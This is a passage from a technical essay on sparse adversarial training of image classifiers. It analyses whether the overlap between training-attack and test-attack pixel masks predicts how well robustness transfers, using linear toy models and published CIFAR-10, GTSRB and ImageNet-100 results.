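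The ceiling probably depends on how easy the model is to fool. sPGD stops at its first success, so on a vulnerable model it may keep most of its random starting mask. Two runs would then have little overlap, even if the model's gradients strongly favoured certain pixels. Zhong and colleagues note that the attack in 20-step sAT also stops early. Running every attack for the same number of steps would reduce this effect, but the masks would no longer be the ones used in training.

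C is not a strict upper limit, because a 120-pixel training mask can contain more of T than the mask from a second 20-pixel run of the test attack does. When the budgets differ, a fairer ceiling is how much of the smaller mask lies inside the larger when the test attack is run once at each budget.

### Pixels, colour channels and near misses

A mask can list either whole pixels or individual colour channels. Zhong and Liu's masks list whole pixels, so an attack that changes only the red channel of a pixel overlaps completely with one that changes only the blue channel of the same pixel. If the masks listed channels, the two attacks would not overlap.

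In the 1,024-pixel example, the choice makes no difference if both attacks change all three channels of every selected pixel, because 24 shared channels out of 60 is still 0.40. If each attack instead changes one randomly chosen channel per pixel, the 8 shared pixels contain about 2.7 shared channels on average, and the overlap rate falls to 0.13.

Attacks may need to be altered before their masks can be compared. For example, Zhong and colleagues changed a term in the sparse attack σ-zero to limit the number of pixels it changes. The position plots in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* avoid the need for such alterations by using colour to show which channels of each pixel change.

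All of these measures also treat neighbouring pixels as unrelated. If every pixel in the training mask lies just outside the test mask, the overlap rate is zero, even though an image network usually processes neighbouring pixels together. To account for this, a test pixel can be counted as covered if the training attack changes it or any of its eight neighbours. This enlarges a 20-pixel training mask to as many as 180 pixels and raises chance overlap from 2% to as much as 18%, so the chance baseline must be computed with the same rule.

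### Which model supplies the masks

An attack's mask depends on the model it runs against. Running both attacks on an ordinary model shows whether they tend to change the same pixels before adversarial training. Only this overlap can be computed before that training, which matters if overlap is to serve as a predictor. Running both on the adversarially trained model accounts for how the test attack's mask changes in response to the training.

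A third option is to record the training masks while training is under way and compare them with the test attack's masks on the finished model. This comes closest to asking whether the model has practised on the pixels that the test attack later uses. It requires a rule for combining masks from many epochs, and simply pooling them is a poor one. An attack that chose 20 random pixels in each of 100 epochs would change about 86% of the image's pixels at least once:

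$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{20}{1024}\right)^{100} \approx 0.86.$$

Nearly any test attack would overlap heavily with a pool of all the pixels that the training attack changed in any epoch. Averaging the overlap rate across epochs avoids this problem because it accounts for how often the training attack changed each pixel.

Zhong and colleagues computed their masks on networks trained with 20-step sAT, using a separate network for each training budget, so both the network and the mask size change as the budget rises from 20 to 120 pixels in their plot. Running the training attack at all three budgets on one fixed network would show how much of the increase in overlap comes from the budget alone. The caption is also unclear about whether the images come from the training set or the test set. This could matter because a network may have become less sensitive to particular pixels in the images it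 trained on.

### Failed attacks and averages

Some attacks fail, so the experimenter must decide what to do with their masks. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, one network trained with 20-step sAT correctly classified 84.5% of unaltered images and 36.2% under Sparse-AutoAttack. The attack therefore changed a correct answer to a wrong one on about 48% of images. Another 15.5% were misclassified before any attack, so they have no natural test mask.

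If an attack fails, its final mask may be close to random. Zhong and Liu's pseudocode for sPGD returns the last perturbation tried, not the one with the highest loss, and a random restart may have replaced the scores only a few steps earlier. Including these masks would tend to lower the average overlap. For instance, if overlap averaged 0.50 on the 48% of images where the attack succeeded and 0.02 on the rest, the overall average would be about 0.25.

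Leaving out failed attacks causes a different problem, because the remaining images are those on which training did not protect the model, and they may not be typical. A stronger model also leaves fewer of them. It is safer to report successful and failed attacks separately, with the number of images in each group.

Sparse-AutoAttack normally stops at the first successful mask for each image. The public code for *Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models against l0 Bounded Adversarial Perturbations* can also run its three attacks separately. This gives an equivalent robust accuracy but up to three successful masks for the same image, so the overlap rate may depend on which mask the experimenter keeps.

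If the test masks vary in size, the average overlap can depend on how the images are weighted. Suppose one test mask contains a single pixel, which the training mask also contains, and another contains 19 pixels, of which the training mask contains one. Averaging the two overlap rates, which gives each image equal weight, yields (1 + 1/19)/2, or 0.53. Pooling the pixels, which gives each pixel equal weight, yields 2/20, or 0.10.

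Even an average over equal-sized masks can hide differences between images. An average of 0.40 could mean that every image has an overlap rate of 0.40, or that 40% of images have complete overlap and the rest have none. Zhong and colleagues plot the whole distribution, so the two cases are easy to tell apart.

### Inserted words and bytes

Changing a pixel's colour leaves the pixel in the same place, but an attack on a text or computer file may insert material and shift everything after it. For example, a training attack on the sentence "The plot was thin but charming" replaces "thin", the fourth word, with "slight". A test attack on the same sentence inserts "rather" and replaces "thin" with "slim", producing "The plot was rather slim but charming", in which "slim" is the fifth word.

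Comparing the test attack's sentence with the original word by word suggests that the attack changed positions 4, 5, 6 and 7, so the overlap rate is 1/4. Aligning the sentences first shows one insertion and one replacement, so the overlap rate is 1/2 if the insertion counts as a position and 1 if only the original words count.

When attacks add bytes to a file, their overlap depends on what counts as a position. Suppose one attack appends 100 bytes to a program and another appends 50. They share 50 positions if each new byte counts as a position, but only one if the end of the file counts as a single insertion point. Chance overlap is also ambiguous, because calculating it requires a fixed number of available positions, and an attack that can append bytes may not have one.

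Aligning the original file with the altered one may not identify a unique position for an insertion. Inserting a zero byte anywhere in a run of zeros produces the same file, so alignment can't determine where the attack inserted it. If the attack logs its edits relative to the original file, the position is known, but the experimenter must still decide whether insertions at different points in the run count as the same position.

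## Why shared positions might carry robustness, shown in a linear model

The case for using overlap as a predictor rests on a short argument:

1. Training on attacks that change certain positions makes the model rely less on those positions.
2. A test attack that changes the same positions then does less damage.
3. Robustness should therefore transfer better when the two attacks share more positions.

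Zhong and colleagues seem to use similar reasoning when they suggest that a larger training budget partly makes up for poorly chosen pixels. Their plot shows overlap, but not how much the network relies on each pixel.

The argument is easy to check for a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the features, f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, and predicts class +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. The size of each weight, |wᵢ|, measures how much the classifier relies on position i. If y is the correct label, the margin is y × f(x), which is positive when the prediction is correct.

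### Does training lower reliance?

Most of the theory concerns dense attacks. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift every feature by up to ε, and does most harm by shifting each one against the sign of its weight. This lowers the margin by ε Σ|wᵢ|. If μᵢ is the average of y × xᵢ, which measures how well feature i agrees with the label, the average margin under attack is

$$\sum_i \big(w_i\mu_i - \epsilon|w_i|\big).$$

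A positive weight therefore helps only if μᵢ exceeds ε. With ε = 0.1, a weight of 1 adds 0.4 to the average margin if μᵢ = 0.5, but subtracts 0.05 if μᵢ = 0.05.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) shows this threshold in a linear classifier that distinguishes two handwritten digits. The ordinary classifier used even weakly correlated pixels, while the robust one gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a cut-off that depended on ε. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) proves that ℓ∞ adversarial training tends to shrink the weights of weak or irrelevant features much more aggressively than ordinary training does.

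In a neural network, the gradient of the output with respect to the input acts like the weights of a linear model, but only for small changes to the input. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) reports that adversarial training systematically reduces the average ℓ1 norm of these gradients.

So adversarial training can lower a model's reliance on the positions an attack changes, but the size of the drop also depends on how strong the feature at each position is. An ℓ∞ attack can change every position, yet weak features lose most of their weight while strong ones keep more of theirs.

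In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) trained linear classifiers against something closer to a sparse attack, an adversary that sets up to K features of each example to zero. The adversary does the most harm by deleting the K features with the largest values of y × wⱼ × xⱼ, because these contribute most to the correct answer. In one artificial problem, the rule that generated the labels gave one feature a weight of 5 and the other 19 a weight of −2 each. When the strong feature was missing from more of the test data, the error of an ordinary classifier rose, but that of a classifier trained with K = 1 stayed roughly constant.

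The training adversary had deleted that same feature in every positive example where its value was 1. Shared positions and robustness occurred together here, as the argument predicts. But the adversary could delete any feature, so the experiment doesn't show what training on the strong feature alone would have achieved.

### Six features and a fixed mask

In this invented example, the weights after training are assumed rather than learned. A classifier has six features, all equal to +1, and the correct label is +1. An attacker may flip any two features to −1. Flipping feature i lowers the margin by 2wᵢ, so the best attack flips the two features with the largest weights.

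Suppose ordinary training gives the weights (5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1). The margin is 16, and flipping features 1 and 2 reduces it to 16 − 2(5 + 4) = −2, so the attack succeeds.

Now suppose adversarial training always attacks features 1 and 2 and changes the weights to (1, 1, 3, 2, 1, 1). The unaltered margin falls to 9, but the old attack leaves 9 − 2(1 + 1) = 5, so it fails. An adaptive attacker flips features 3 and 4 instead, which leaves 9 − 2(3 + 2) = −1.

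The overlap rate between the training attack and the best test attack fell from 1 to 0 after training, because the best test attack moved to different positions. An overlap rate computed on the original model would have wrongly predicted that the trained model was safe.

The argument does better if the test mask stays put:

| Features flipped | Overlap rate with the training mask | Margin before | Margin after |
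|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | −2 | 5 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 6 | −1 |
| 5 and 6 | 0 | 12 | 5 |

Let S be the training mask, T the test mask, and rᵢ the amount by which training reduces the weight of feature i. If the other weights don't change, the change in margin under the test attack is

$$2\sum_{i\in S\cap T} r_i \;-\; \sum_{i\in S} r_i.$$

The subtracted term is the amount of evidence the classifier loses through training, even on unaltered inputs, which is 4 + 3 = 7 here. The margin rises only if the shared positions account for more than half of this loss. Feature 1 accounts for 4 of the 7 and feature 2 for 3, so the margin rises for a test mask that shares feature 1 and falls for one that shares feature 2, although both have an overlap rate of 0.5. Flipping features 3 and 4 fools the trained classifier but did not fool the original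 one.

Training harder on the same mask makes this worse. If the weights of features 1 and 2 fall to zero, attacking those features has no effect and leaves a margin of 7, while attacking features 3 and 4 reduces the margin to −3.

If the training attack always sets features 1 and 2 to −1, whatever their weights, the classifier could learn to treat −1 in those features as a sign of class +1. With weights (−1, −1, 3, 2, 1, 1), the margin is 5 on the unaltered input and 9 under the training attack. Zhong and colleagues' one-step network also did better under its training attack than on unaltered images, though the cause may have been different.

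### A moving mask

Suppose instead that the training attack can choose a new mask at each step and always flips the two features with the largest weights. If training keeps lowering those weights and raising the others, with the total held at 9, the weights can settle only when all six equal 1.5. Flipping any two features then leaves 9 − 2(1.5 + 1.5) = 3, so no two-feature attack succeeds.

This robustness doesn't depend on the training and test masks matching. Of the 15 possible two-feature masks, 6 share no features with any given mask, 8 share one, and 1 (the mask itself) shares both, so the average overlap rate is one third, the same as chance.

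Equal weights are a general solution for this kind of attack. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), which designs a linear malware detector, scales the weights so that their absolute values sum to 1 and limits each feature to the range from 0 to 1. If an attacker changes K features, the average fall in the score per changed feature is then at most

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|w_{(k)}| \;\le\; \max_j |w_j|,$$

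where w₍₁₎, w₍₂₎ and so on are the weights in descending order of absolute value. Equal weights make the largest weight as small as possible.

The same quantity explains why the fixed mask failed. A two-flip attack on the six-feature classifier succeeds if the two largest weights average more than 25% of the total. They average 28.1% in the original classifier, 27.8% after fixed-mask training and 16.7% with equal weights. Fixed-mask training moved the largest weights to other features but barely reduced their share of the total.

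*A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) reaches a similar result for spatial attacks. In its theoretical setting, the most robust linear classifier weights every feature it uses equally, which makes spatial attacks ineffective.

Spreading the weight can reduce accuracy if some features are much more informative than others. It also works against ℓ∞ training, which tends to concentrate weight on fewer features. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* describes this as a trade-off between security and sparsity, since a classifier that uses few features is easy to fool by changing those few.

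In the six-feature example, suppose ℓ∞ training removes the two weakest weights and leaves (5, 4, 3, 2, 0, 0). Flipping features 1 and 2 now leaves a margin of −4, compared with −2 before. The dense training attack changes every position, so its overlap rate with any sparse attack is 1. Yet training against it makes this classifier easier to fool with a sparse attack. Real networks need not behave this way. Croce and Hein found that ℓ2 adversarial training made ℓ0 attacks somewhat less effective.

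### Fixed and moving patches on real images

*Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020) compared fixed and moving masks in neural networks. The attack replaces an 8 × 8 square of a 32 × 32 image, so its mask always contains 64 adjacent pixels. The patch stayed outside the central 10 × 10 region to avoid hiding the object. During training, it appeared either at one fixed location near the top left corner or at random locations. The test attacks used the fixed location, random locations, or a search that moved the patch in whichever direction raised the loss most.

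They used CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic-sign photographs. The table converts their error rates to robust accuracy.

| Dataset | Training | Fixed patch (%) | Random patch (%) | Optimised location (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | Ordinary | 87.5 | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| GTSRB | Fixed patch | 97.0 | 14.4 | 6.1 |
| GTSRB | Random patch | 96.6 | 88.7 | 83.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
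| CIFAR-10 | Fixed patch | 36.6 | 17.9 | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random patch | 49.0 | 39.1 | 36.7 |

On GTSRB, the results closely resemble the six-feature example. Training on the fixed patch protected that location and little else, while training on random patches protected almost everywhere. But the fixed location was a fairly weak place to attack, because even the ordinary network classified 87.5% of images correctly with the patch there.

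Rao and colleagues did not measure overlap, but we can estimate it from the geometry. If random patches land uniformly on the permitted locations, they share on average about 10% of their pixels with the fixed patch and about 8.5% with each other. Fixed and random training therefore have nearly the same average overlap with a random test patch, yet robust accuracy on GTSRB was 14.4% with fixed training and 88.7% with random training. The estimate is rough because the evaluation kept the most harmful result from 33 restarts, and the successful patches were probably not uniformly distributed.

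The overlap rate averaged over training doesn't capture this difference. Pooling the training masks would, since random patches eventually cover the whole permitted area and the fixed patch never does. But a pooled mask that covers the whole area still can't be used to rank test attacks.

Covering the right positions isn't enough either. Rao and colleagues also trained networks on randomly placed patches with random colours. Against random adversarial patches, these networks reached 30.8% on GTSRB, better than fixed-patch adversarial training, so Rao and colleagues suggested that location may matter more than content. But on CIFAR-10, random colours reached only 0.3%, compared with 17.9% for fixed-patch adversarial training.

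The argument from reliance also can't easily explain one result on CIFAR-10. Against the fixed patch, random-patch training gave 49.0% accuracy and fixed-patch training gave 36.6%, even though only fixed-patch training overlapped completely with the test. The gap was wider when both training attacks ran for 50 steps instead of 25, with accuracies of 86.8% and 54.7%.

Letting the training attack search for harmful locations raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the optimised test patch from 36.7% to 54.9%, but the search took extra computation. When Rao and colleagues gave each training attack the same number of passes through the network, random placement reached 64.3% on CIFAR-10 and location search reached 43.5%.

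Their heatmaps of final patch locations show that a patch could fool the ordinary network from nearly every permitted location, but after adversarial patch training it had to move to specific locations to succeed. The test mask therefore adapts to training in real networks too, though it has fewer effective locations to move to once training has removed enough weak spots.

### What a linear model leaves out

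A linear classifier adds up its weighted features, and changing how it adds them can make it robust without training on attacks. *Robust Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2021) uses a truncated sum, which multiplies each feature by its weight, discards the k largest and k smallest products, and adds the rest.

With k = 2 and the original weights (5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1), truncation leaves a score of 3 + 2 = 5 on the unaltered input. Flipping features 1 and 2 changes the products to −5, −4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, and truncation leaves 1 + 1 = 2. Any two flips create two negative products, which truncation removes, so the score stays positive. This example has no training mask for the test mask to overlap with. For neural networks, *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) reports that combining truncation with adversarial training is crucial for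 resisting ℓ0 attacks.

The linear model also gives each position a fixed effect, whereas positions in a network interact. If the six-feature score had an extra term, 2x₅x₆, flipping feature 6 alone would lower the score by 6, but flipping it after feature 5 would raise the score by 2. A shared position could therefore help one attack and hinder another. *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) divided ℓ2 perturbations into groups of pixels and found strong interactions within each group and relatively weak ones between groups. Two masks might therefore share many pixels but few complete groups.

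Convolution, the main operation in most image networks, applies the same small set of weights at every location. Training on a patch in one corner adjusts weights that the network also uses elsewhere, so robustness could spread to positions the training attack never changed. This may help explain why fixed-patch training on CIFAR-10 gave some protection against random patches, although Rao and colleagues did not test this. The GTSRB results suggest the effect can be small.

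Convolution also combines neighbouring pixels, so perturbations under two masks that are close but don't overlap may exploit much the same weakness. *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* (2021) cites earlier evidence that a successful one-pixel attack often also works when moved to a nearby pixel.

Pooling layers can make different positions interchangeable. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small block. If a block contains 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, raising any one of the four values to 1 changes the layer's output from 0.9 to 1. Two attacks that each raise a different value to 1 share no positions, but the rest of the network receives the same input from both.

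## Experiments with sparse attacks on images

The closest thing to a direct test of this argument comes from an attempt to reduce the computation needed for sparse adversarial training. Each of the 20 sPGD steps in sAT and sTRADES needs a forward and backward pass through the network. Updating the weights takes one more, so each batch needs 21 passes, compared with two for a one-step attack. Zhong and colleagues tried the one-step version, found that it failed badly, and compared masks to find out why.

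The mask comparisons use CIFAR-10 and a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18. The table shows robust accuracy under the test attack, sAA, which can change up to 20 pixels.

| Training method | One-step sPGD (%) | 20-step sPGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| sAT | 0.0 | 36.2 |
| sTRADES | 31.0 | 61.7 |

Cutting the attack to one step cost sTRADES half its robust accuracy and sAT all of it.

### Catastrophic overfitting

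Zhong and colleagues describe the failure of one-step sAT as catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the weak attack it trains on but has no robustness to stronger ones. In dense training, this happens within a few batches, as the network reaches perfect accuracy under the one-step attack and zero under multi-step attacks.

Sparse training failed differently. Zhong and colleagues trained networks for 100 epochs on one-step sPGD with budgets of 20, 40 and 120 pixels, and all three scored 0.0% under sAA. There was no sudden jump, but accuracy on unaltered images kept fluctuating through the final phase of training, and the networks classified attacked training images more accurately than the originals. Starting the attack from random noise, which helps in dense training, did not prevent the failure.

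Earlier work on ℓ1 training also linked catastrophic overfitting to the choice of positions. *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) attributes it to overfitting to sparse perturbations. The usual ℓ1 attack changes only the K coordinates with the largest gradients at each step. Zhong and Liu note that other ℓ1 attacks can find less sparse perturbations that it misses. Jiang and colleagues replace it with Fast-EG-ℓ1, which does not select coordinates this way, and report that their method trains stably with a single step.

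### Separating values from positions

The standard explanation of catastrophic overfitting for dense attacks is based on perturbation size. A one-step attack takes a single large step, and the network can learn to resist perturbations of that size while smaller ones in the same direction still fool it.

The first section gave the result of this check for the network trained on 20 pixels. Zhong and colleagues ran it on all three failed networks by adding αδ to each image, where δ is the one-step, 20-pixel perturbation and α ranges from 0 to 1. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

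| Training budget | α = 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | sAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 77.5 | 69.1 | 80.4 | 88.0 | 90.2 | 90.4 | 0.0 |
| 40 pixels | 70.2 | 64.3 | 79.8 | 87.4 | 89.6 | 89.6 | 0.0 |
| 120 pixels | 32.5 | 24.5 | 41.5 | 65.2 | 72.8 | 67.6 | 0.0 |

If size were the main problem, some intermediate α should have brought accuracy close to zero. But the lowest accuracy in each row, at α = 0.2, is only 6 to 8 points below accuracy on unaltered images. One network's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 69.1%, which means that at least 8.4% of images became misclassified, so Zhong and colleagues' claim that this kind of scaling can't find successful adversarial examples is slightly too strong. However, sAA reduced the same network's accuracy to zero.

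The other evidence is the normalised ℓ0 distance between one-step and sAA perturbations, which implies an overlap rate of at most one quarter. The true rate could be no higher than chance. If the attacks never chose the same colour at a shared pixel, two random 20-pixel masks would give an average distance of about 1.98, which is within the plotted range.

Together, these results make poor positions the likelier cause, but they leave two gaps. First, the scaling test used networks trained on the one-step attack, while the distances came from networks trained with 20-step sAT, so no network had both tests. Second, scaling changes all the colour values in proportion. A 20-pixel perturbation has 60 of these values, and the test tried only a few points along one line in that 60-dimensional space. Different colours at the same pixels might have fooled the network. An experimenter could check this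 by holding the one-step mask fixed and running a long attack on the colours alone. If that attack also failed, poor positions would clearly be the cause.

Zhong and colleagues also tried eight methods that prevent catastrophic overfitting in dense training, after a thorough search for good settings.

| Method | Robust accuracy under sAA (%) |
|---|---|
| ATTA, GradAlign, FLC Pool, N-LAP | 0.0 |
| N-AAER | 0.1 |
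| Free-AT | 8.9 |
| Fast-BAT | 14.1 |
| NuAT | 51.9 |
| 20-step sTRADES, for comparison | 61.7 |

They argue that most such methods do little to improve the choice of pixels, because the ℓ0 budget is non-convex and needs its own projection step. GradAlign, for example, encourages the network's gradients on original and altered images to point the same way. ATTA and Free-AT also did badly, even though both were designed to reuse a perturbation over several updates, which should give a poor mask some chance to improve.

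NuAT is harder to fit into the argument. It penalizes differences between the network's outputs on original and altered images, and has no special mechanism for finding better pixels. Yet it came within 10 points of 20-step sTRADES.

### Overlap at larger training budgets

Zhong and colleagues suggest that a larger training budget partly makes up for poor pixel positions. If so, overlap and robust accuracy should rise together. In their plot, overlap rises as the training budget increases from 20 to 80 to 120 pixels.

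The paper gives no averages, but the plot's horizontal axis ends at 0.5. Even when allowed to change 120 pixels, the training attack apparently missed at least half of the pixels that sAA changed on nearly every image.

Chance alone would raise the average overlap rate by 0.098 between the smallest and largest of these budgets. That would be about half of a measured rise of 0.20, or about a third of a rise of 0.30. If both attacks picked pixels at random from the same half of the image's pixels, the rise from chance would be 0.195.

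Overlap also varies by chance from image to image. A random 120-pixel mask contains five or more of sAA's 20 pixels on about 7% of images, and six or more on about 2%. At the largest budget, chance could therefore explain overlap rates of 0.25 or 0.30 on a few images. If rates of 0.40 were common, they would be strong evidence that the overlap exceeds uniform chance.

Zhong and colleagues report no correlation between overlap and robust accuracy. The closest accuracies for comparison come from Zhong and Liu, who trained sTRADES networks on six budgets and tested them all under sAA with 20 pixels.

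| Training budget | Chance overlap (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0 | 34.0 |
| 40 | 3.9 | 39.7 |
| 80 | 7.8 | 54.5 |
| 120 | 11.7 | 61.7 |
| 160 | 15.6 | 60.2 |
| 200 | 19.5 | 55.5 |

At the three budgets in the overlap plot, accuracy rises from 34.0% to 54.5% and then 61.7%, so overlap and robustness increase together. This is only weak evidence that overlap predicts robustness, because three unrelated values would fall in increasing order one time in six. The overlaps also come from sAT networks, while the accuracies come from sTRADES networks, which were trained with a different loss.

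sAT networks are not a very steady basis for the comparison either, since Zhong and Liu found sAT relatively unstable to train. Their sAT networks for test budgets of 10, 15 and 20 pixels classified 86.4%, 80.9% and 84.5% of unaltered images correctly, which doesn't follow the order of the budgets. With only one network at each budget, a difference in overlap could partly reflect an unusually good or bad training run.

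Beyond 120 pixels, accuracy falls by 6.2 points while chance overlap keeps rising. The overlap plot stops at 120, so the actual overlap at larger budgets is unknown. If it continues to rise, the networks with the most overlap are not the most robust.

Besides enlarging the mask, a larger budget makes the training attack stronger, so the network sees more images that it gets wrong. This could raise robustness even if overlap made no difference. A larger budget also removes more of the original image, which could explain why accuracy eventually falls. With the budget fixed at 120 pixels, and so with the same chance overlap, the choice of gradient variant changed sTRADES's robust accuracy by more than 20 points.

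Extra coverage alone can fail to improve robustness, as it did in one-step sAT. Zhong and colleagues say that larger one-step masks overlap more with sAA's masks, but when the budget rose from 20 to 120 pixels, robust accuracy stayed at 0.0% and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 77.5% to 32.5%.

Larger images would make a better test because chance overlap matters less. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Zhong and Liu trained sAT with 1,200 pixels and tested it with 200. The images have 224 × 224 pixels, so chance overlap is 2.4%. The network reached 61.2% under sAA on 500 test images, compared with 1.8% for a network trained on PGD₀ with 200 pixels. The two networks differ in both training attack and budget, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the larger budget. Measuring overlap for sPGD at both 200 and 1,200 pixels would separate the effect of the budget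 from that of the attack, and chance would add only 2 percentage points to any rise in overlap.

### From scattered pixels to rows and patches

The budget experiments all use attacks in which any pixel can enter the mask. Zhong and Liu also tested whether training on scattered pixels protects against masks with a fixed shape. They adapted sPGD and Sparse-RS to change whole rows or square patches, and combined them into a version of sAA for each shape. The table compares an ordinary network with one trained on scattered pixels and one trained on the test shape.

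| Test attack | Pixels changed, at most | Ordinary (%) | Scattered pixels (%) | Same shape (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two 3 × 3 patches | 18 | 1.7 | 46.7 | 72.3 |
| CIFAR-10, one 5 × 5 patch | 25 | 1.7 | 26.7 | 55.9 |
| ImageNet-100, one row | 224 | 5.2 | 65.8 | 76.6 |
| ImageNet-100, two 10 × 10 patches | 200 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 35.8 |

Training on scattered pixels improved robustness to every shape, but by very different amounts. On ImageNet-100, it added 60.6 points against a row but only 6.0 against two patches, although the patches covered slightly fewer pixels. Zhong and Liu did not measure the overlap for these attacks. Chance overlap does not explain the gap, because it depends only on the size of the training mask, which is the same in both cases.

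The networks trained on the same shape were also less robust to the patches than to the row, so some of the gap arises because the patches are a harder test. Even so, training on scattered pixels gave about 85% of the benefit of same-shape training against the row (60.6 of 71.4 points) but about 19% against the patches (6.0 of 31.8). An overlap rate would predict this difference only if it were much higher for the row than for the patches. If it isn't, the arrangement of the pixels matters in a way that counting shared pixels doesn't capture.

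A smaller comparison on CIFAR-10 supports the second possibility. Zhong and Liu tried to strengthen training against 3 × 3 patches either by adding more patches or by making each one larger, with a similar number of changed pixels. Robust accuracy was 72.3% with more patches and 67.9% with larger ones. Chance overlap would be about the same in both cases, but more patches can reach several parts of the image at once. Zhong and Liu did not compare the masks, so the gain might also come from higher overlap.

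### An uneven loss surface

Since a larger budget could not fix one-step sAT, Zhong and colleagues examined the training loss for another cause of the failure. They argue that the loss surface in ℓ0 training is uneven, so a tiny change in the network's weights can abruptly change the direction in which training should move them.

Suppose θ₁ and θ₂ are two nearly identical sets of weights, and δ₁ and δ₂ are the most harmful perturbations for each. If L_ε is the loss under attack, Zhong and colleagues show that

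$$\|\nabla_\theta L_\epsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta L_\epsilon(\theta_2)\| \le L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + L_{\theta x}\|\delta_1-\delta_2\| + 4L_\theta.$$

L_θ limits how quickly the network's outputs change with its weights, while L_θθ and L_θx limit how quickly the gradients of those outputs change with the weights and the input. On a smooth surface, the gradient difference on the left would shrink to zero as θ₁ approached θ₂. Here, only the first term on the right is guaranteed to shrink. If a small weight update makes the attack switch to a very different perturbation, the second term stays large and the gradient may jump.

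The largest possible distance between δ₁ and δ₂ depends on the budget. For the common CIFAR-10 budgets listed in the first section, the maximum ℓ2 distances are:

| Attack budget | Calculation | Maximum distance |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, 360 channel values | √720 | 26.8 |
| ℓ1, 24 | √48 | 6.9 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | √3072 × 16/255 | 3.5 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 2 × 0.5 | 1.0 |

The ℓ0 maximum occurs when the two perturbations each change 360 channel values, with none in common, by the full range from 0 to 1. If both change the same 360 values, the maximum falls to √360, or 19.0. Switching masks can therefore make the surface more uneven, but sparse attacks would still have by far the largest maximum if their masks stayed fixed, because most of that maximum comes from having no limit on how much each pixel can change.

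An upper bound shows only that such jumps are possible. Zhong and colleagues also plotted the loss as the weights moved a short distance in two directions. For ℓ0 training with a budget of one pixel, the loss varied by at least 40. For the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ networks, the ranges marked on the plots were about 0.8, 0.15 and 0.1. All four networks came from one-step training, so failed training might have partly caused the uneven ℓ0 surface, as well as resulted from it.

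### Smoothing the loss

Zhong and colleagues propose a one-step training method called Fast-LS-ℓ0, which makes two changes to the loss. The first is to replace ordinary labels, which give the correct class probability 1 and every other class probability 0, with soft labels, which spread some of the probability over the other classes. For example, (0, 1, 0) might become (0.05, 0.90, 0.05). One existing method builds soft labels from the network's own earlier predictions.

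Their theory limits how much the loss can change when the weights move from θ₁ to θ₂. The limit is proportional to

$$2L_\theta\sum_{i\in S^+} y_i,$$

where yᵢ is the label's probability for class i and S⁺ contains the classes to which the network gives a higher probability after the move. The network's probabilities always sum to 1, so they can't all rise. With a hard label, the sum can still reach 1. With the soft label above, it can reach at most 0.95. That is a small improvement in the worst case, so the bound alone doesn't explain why soft labels would help much in practice.

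The second change is a trade-off loss, which adds the loss on the altered image, weighted by a, to the loss on the original, weighted by 1 − a. The attack affects only the first part, so the term L_θx‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ in the earlier bound is multiplied by a, which is 1/2 when the weights are equal.

sTRADES already uses a loss of this general kind, so the first table in this section gives some idea of the benefit. Switching from sAT to sTRADES raised robust accuracy from 0.0% to 31.0% with a one-step attack and from 36.2% to 61.7% with 20 steps. Zhong and colleagues report that smoothing the loss can eliminate catastrophic overfitting in ℓ0 training and significantly narrow the gap between one-step and multi-step training. Researchers had used similar techniques in dense training to reduce a milder kind of overfitting, but Zhong and colleagues found much larger gains in the sparse case.

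Neither change alters how sPGD selects pixels. sTRADES even uses the same loss as sAT to search for perturbations, so given the same weights, image and random start, the two methods would choose identical masks. This complicates the diagnosis that poor positions cause the failure, because a remedy might then be expected to improve the positions.

The remedy could still improve the masks indirectly. It changes the network's weights and therefore the gradients that guide sPGD, and a smoother network's gradients might lead sPGD closer to the pixels sAA would choose. The published overlap plot includes only sAT networks, so it can't show whether this happens.

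The other possibility is that smoothing lets the network learn more from imperfect masks. A penalty on changes in the output may make the network less sensitive to altered pixels, including those the training attack rarely selects. NuAT also penalises such changes, so its 51.9% fits this explanation. The 31.0% from one-step sTRADES fits too, because sAT scored 0.0% with one-step masks at all three budgets.

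Measuring the overlap between one-step sPGD and sAA on a smoothed network would help decide between the two explanations. If overlap stayed near chance while robust accuracy rose, robustness would have transferred without shared positions. If overlap rose too, an experimenter could train an unsmoothed network on masks taken from the smoothed one. Good results from those masks would suggest that smoothing works by improving positions.

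### Later work

No independent group appears to have repeated the overlap measurement, and no later ℓ0 training study seems to report both overlap and robust accuracy for the same networks. The evidence therefore comes from one research group, one dataset and three training budgets.

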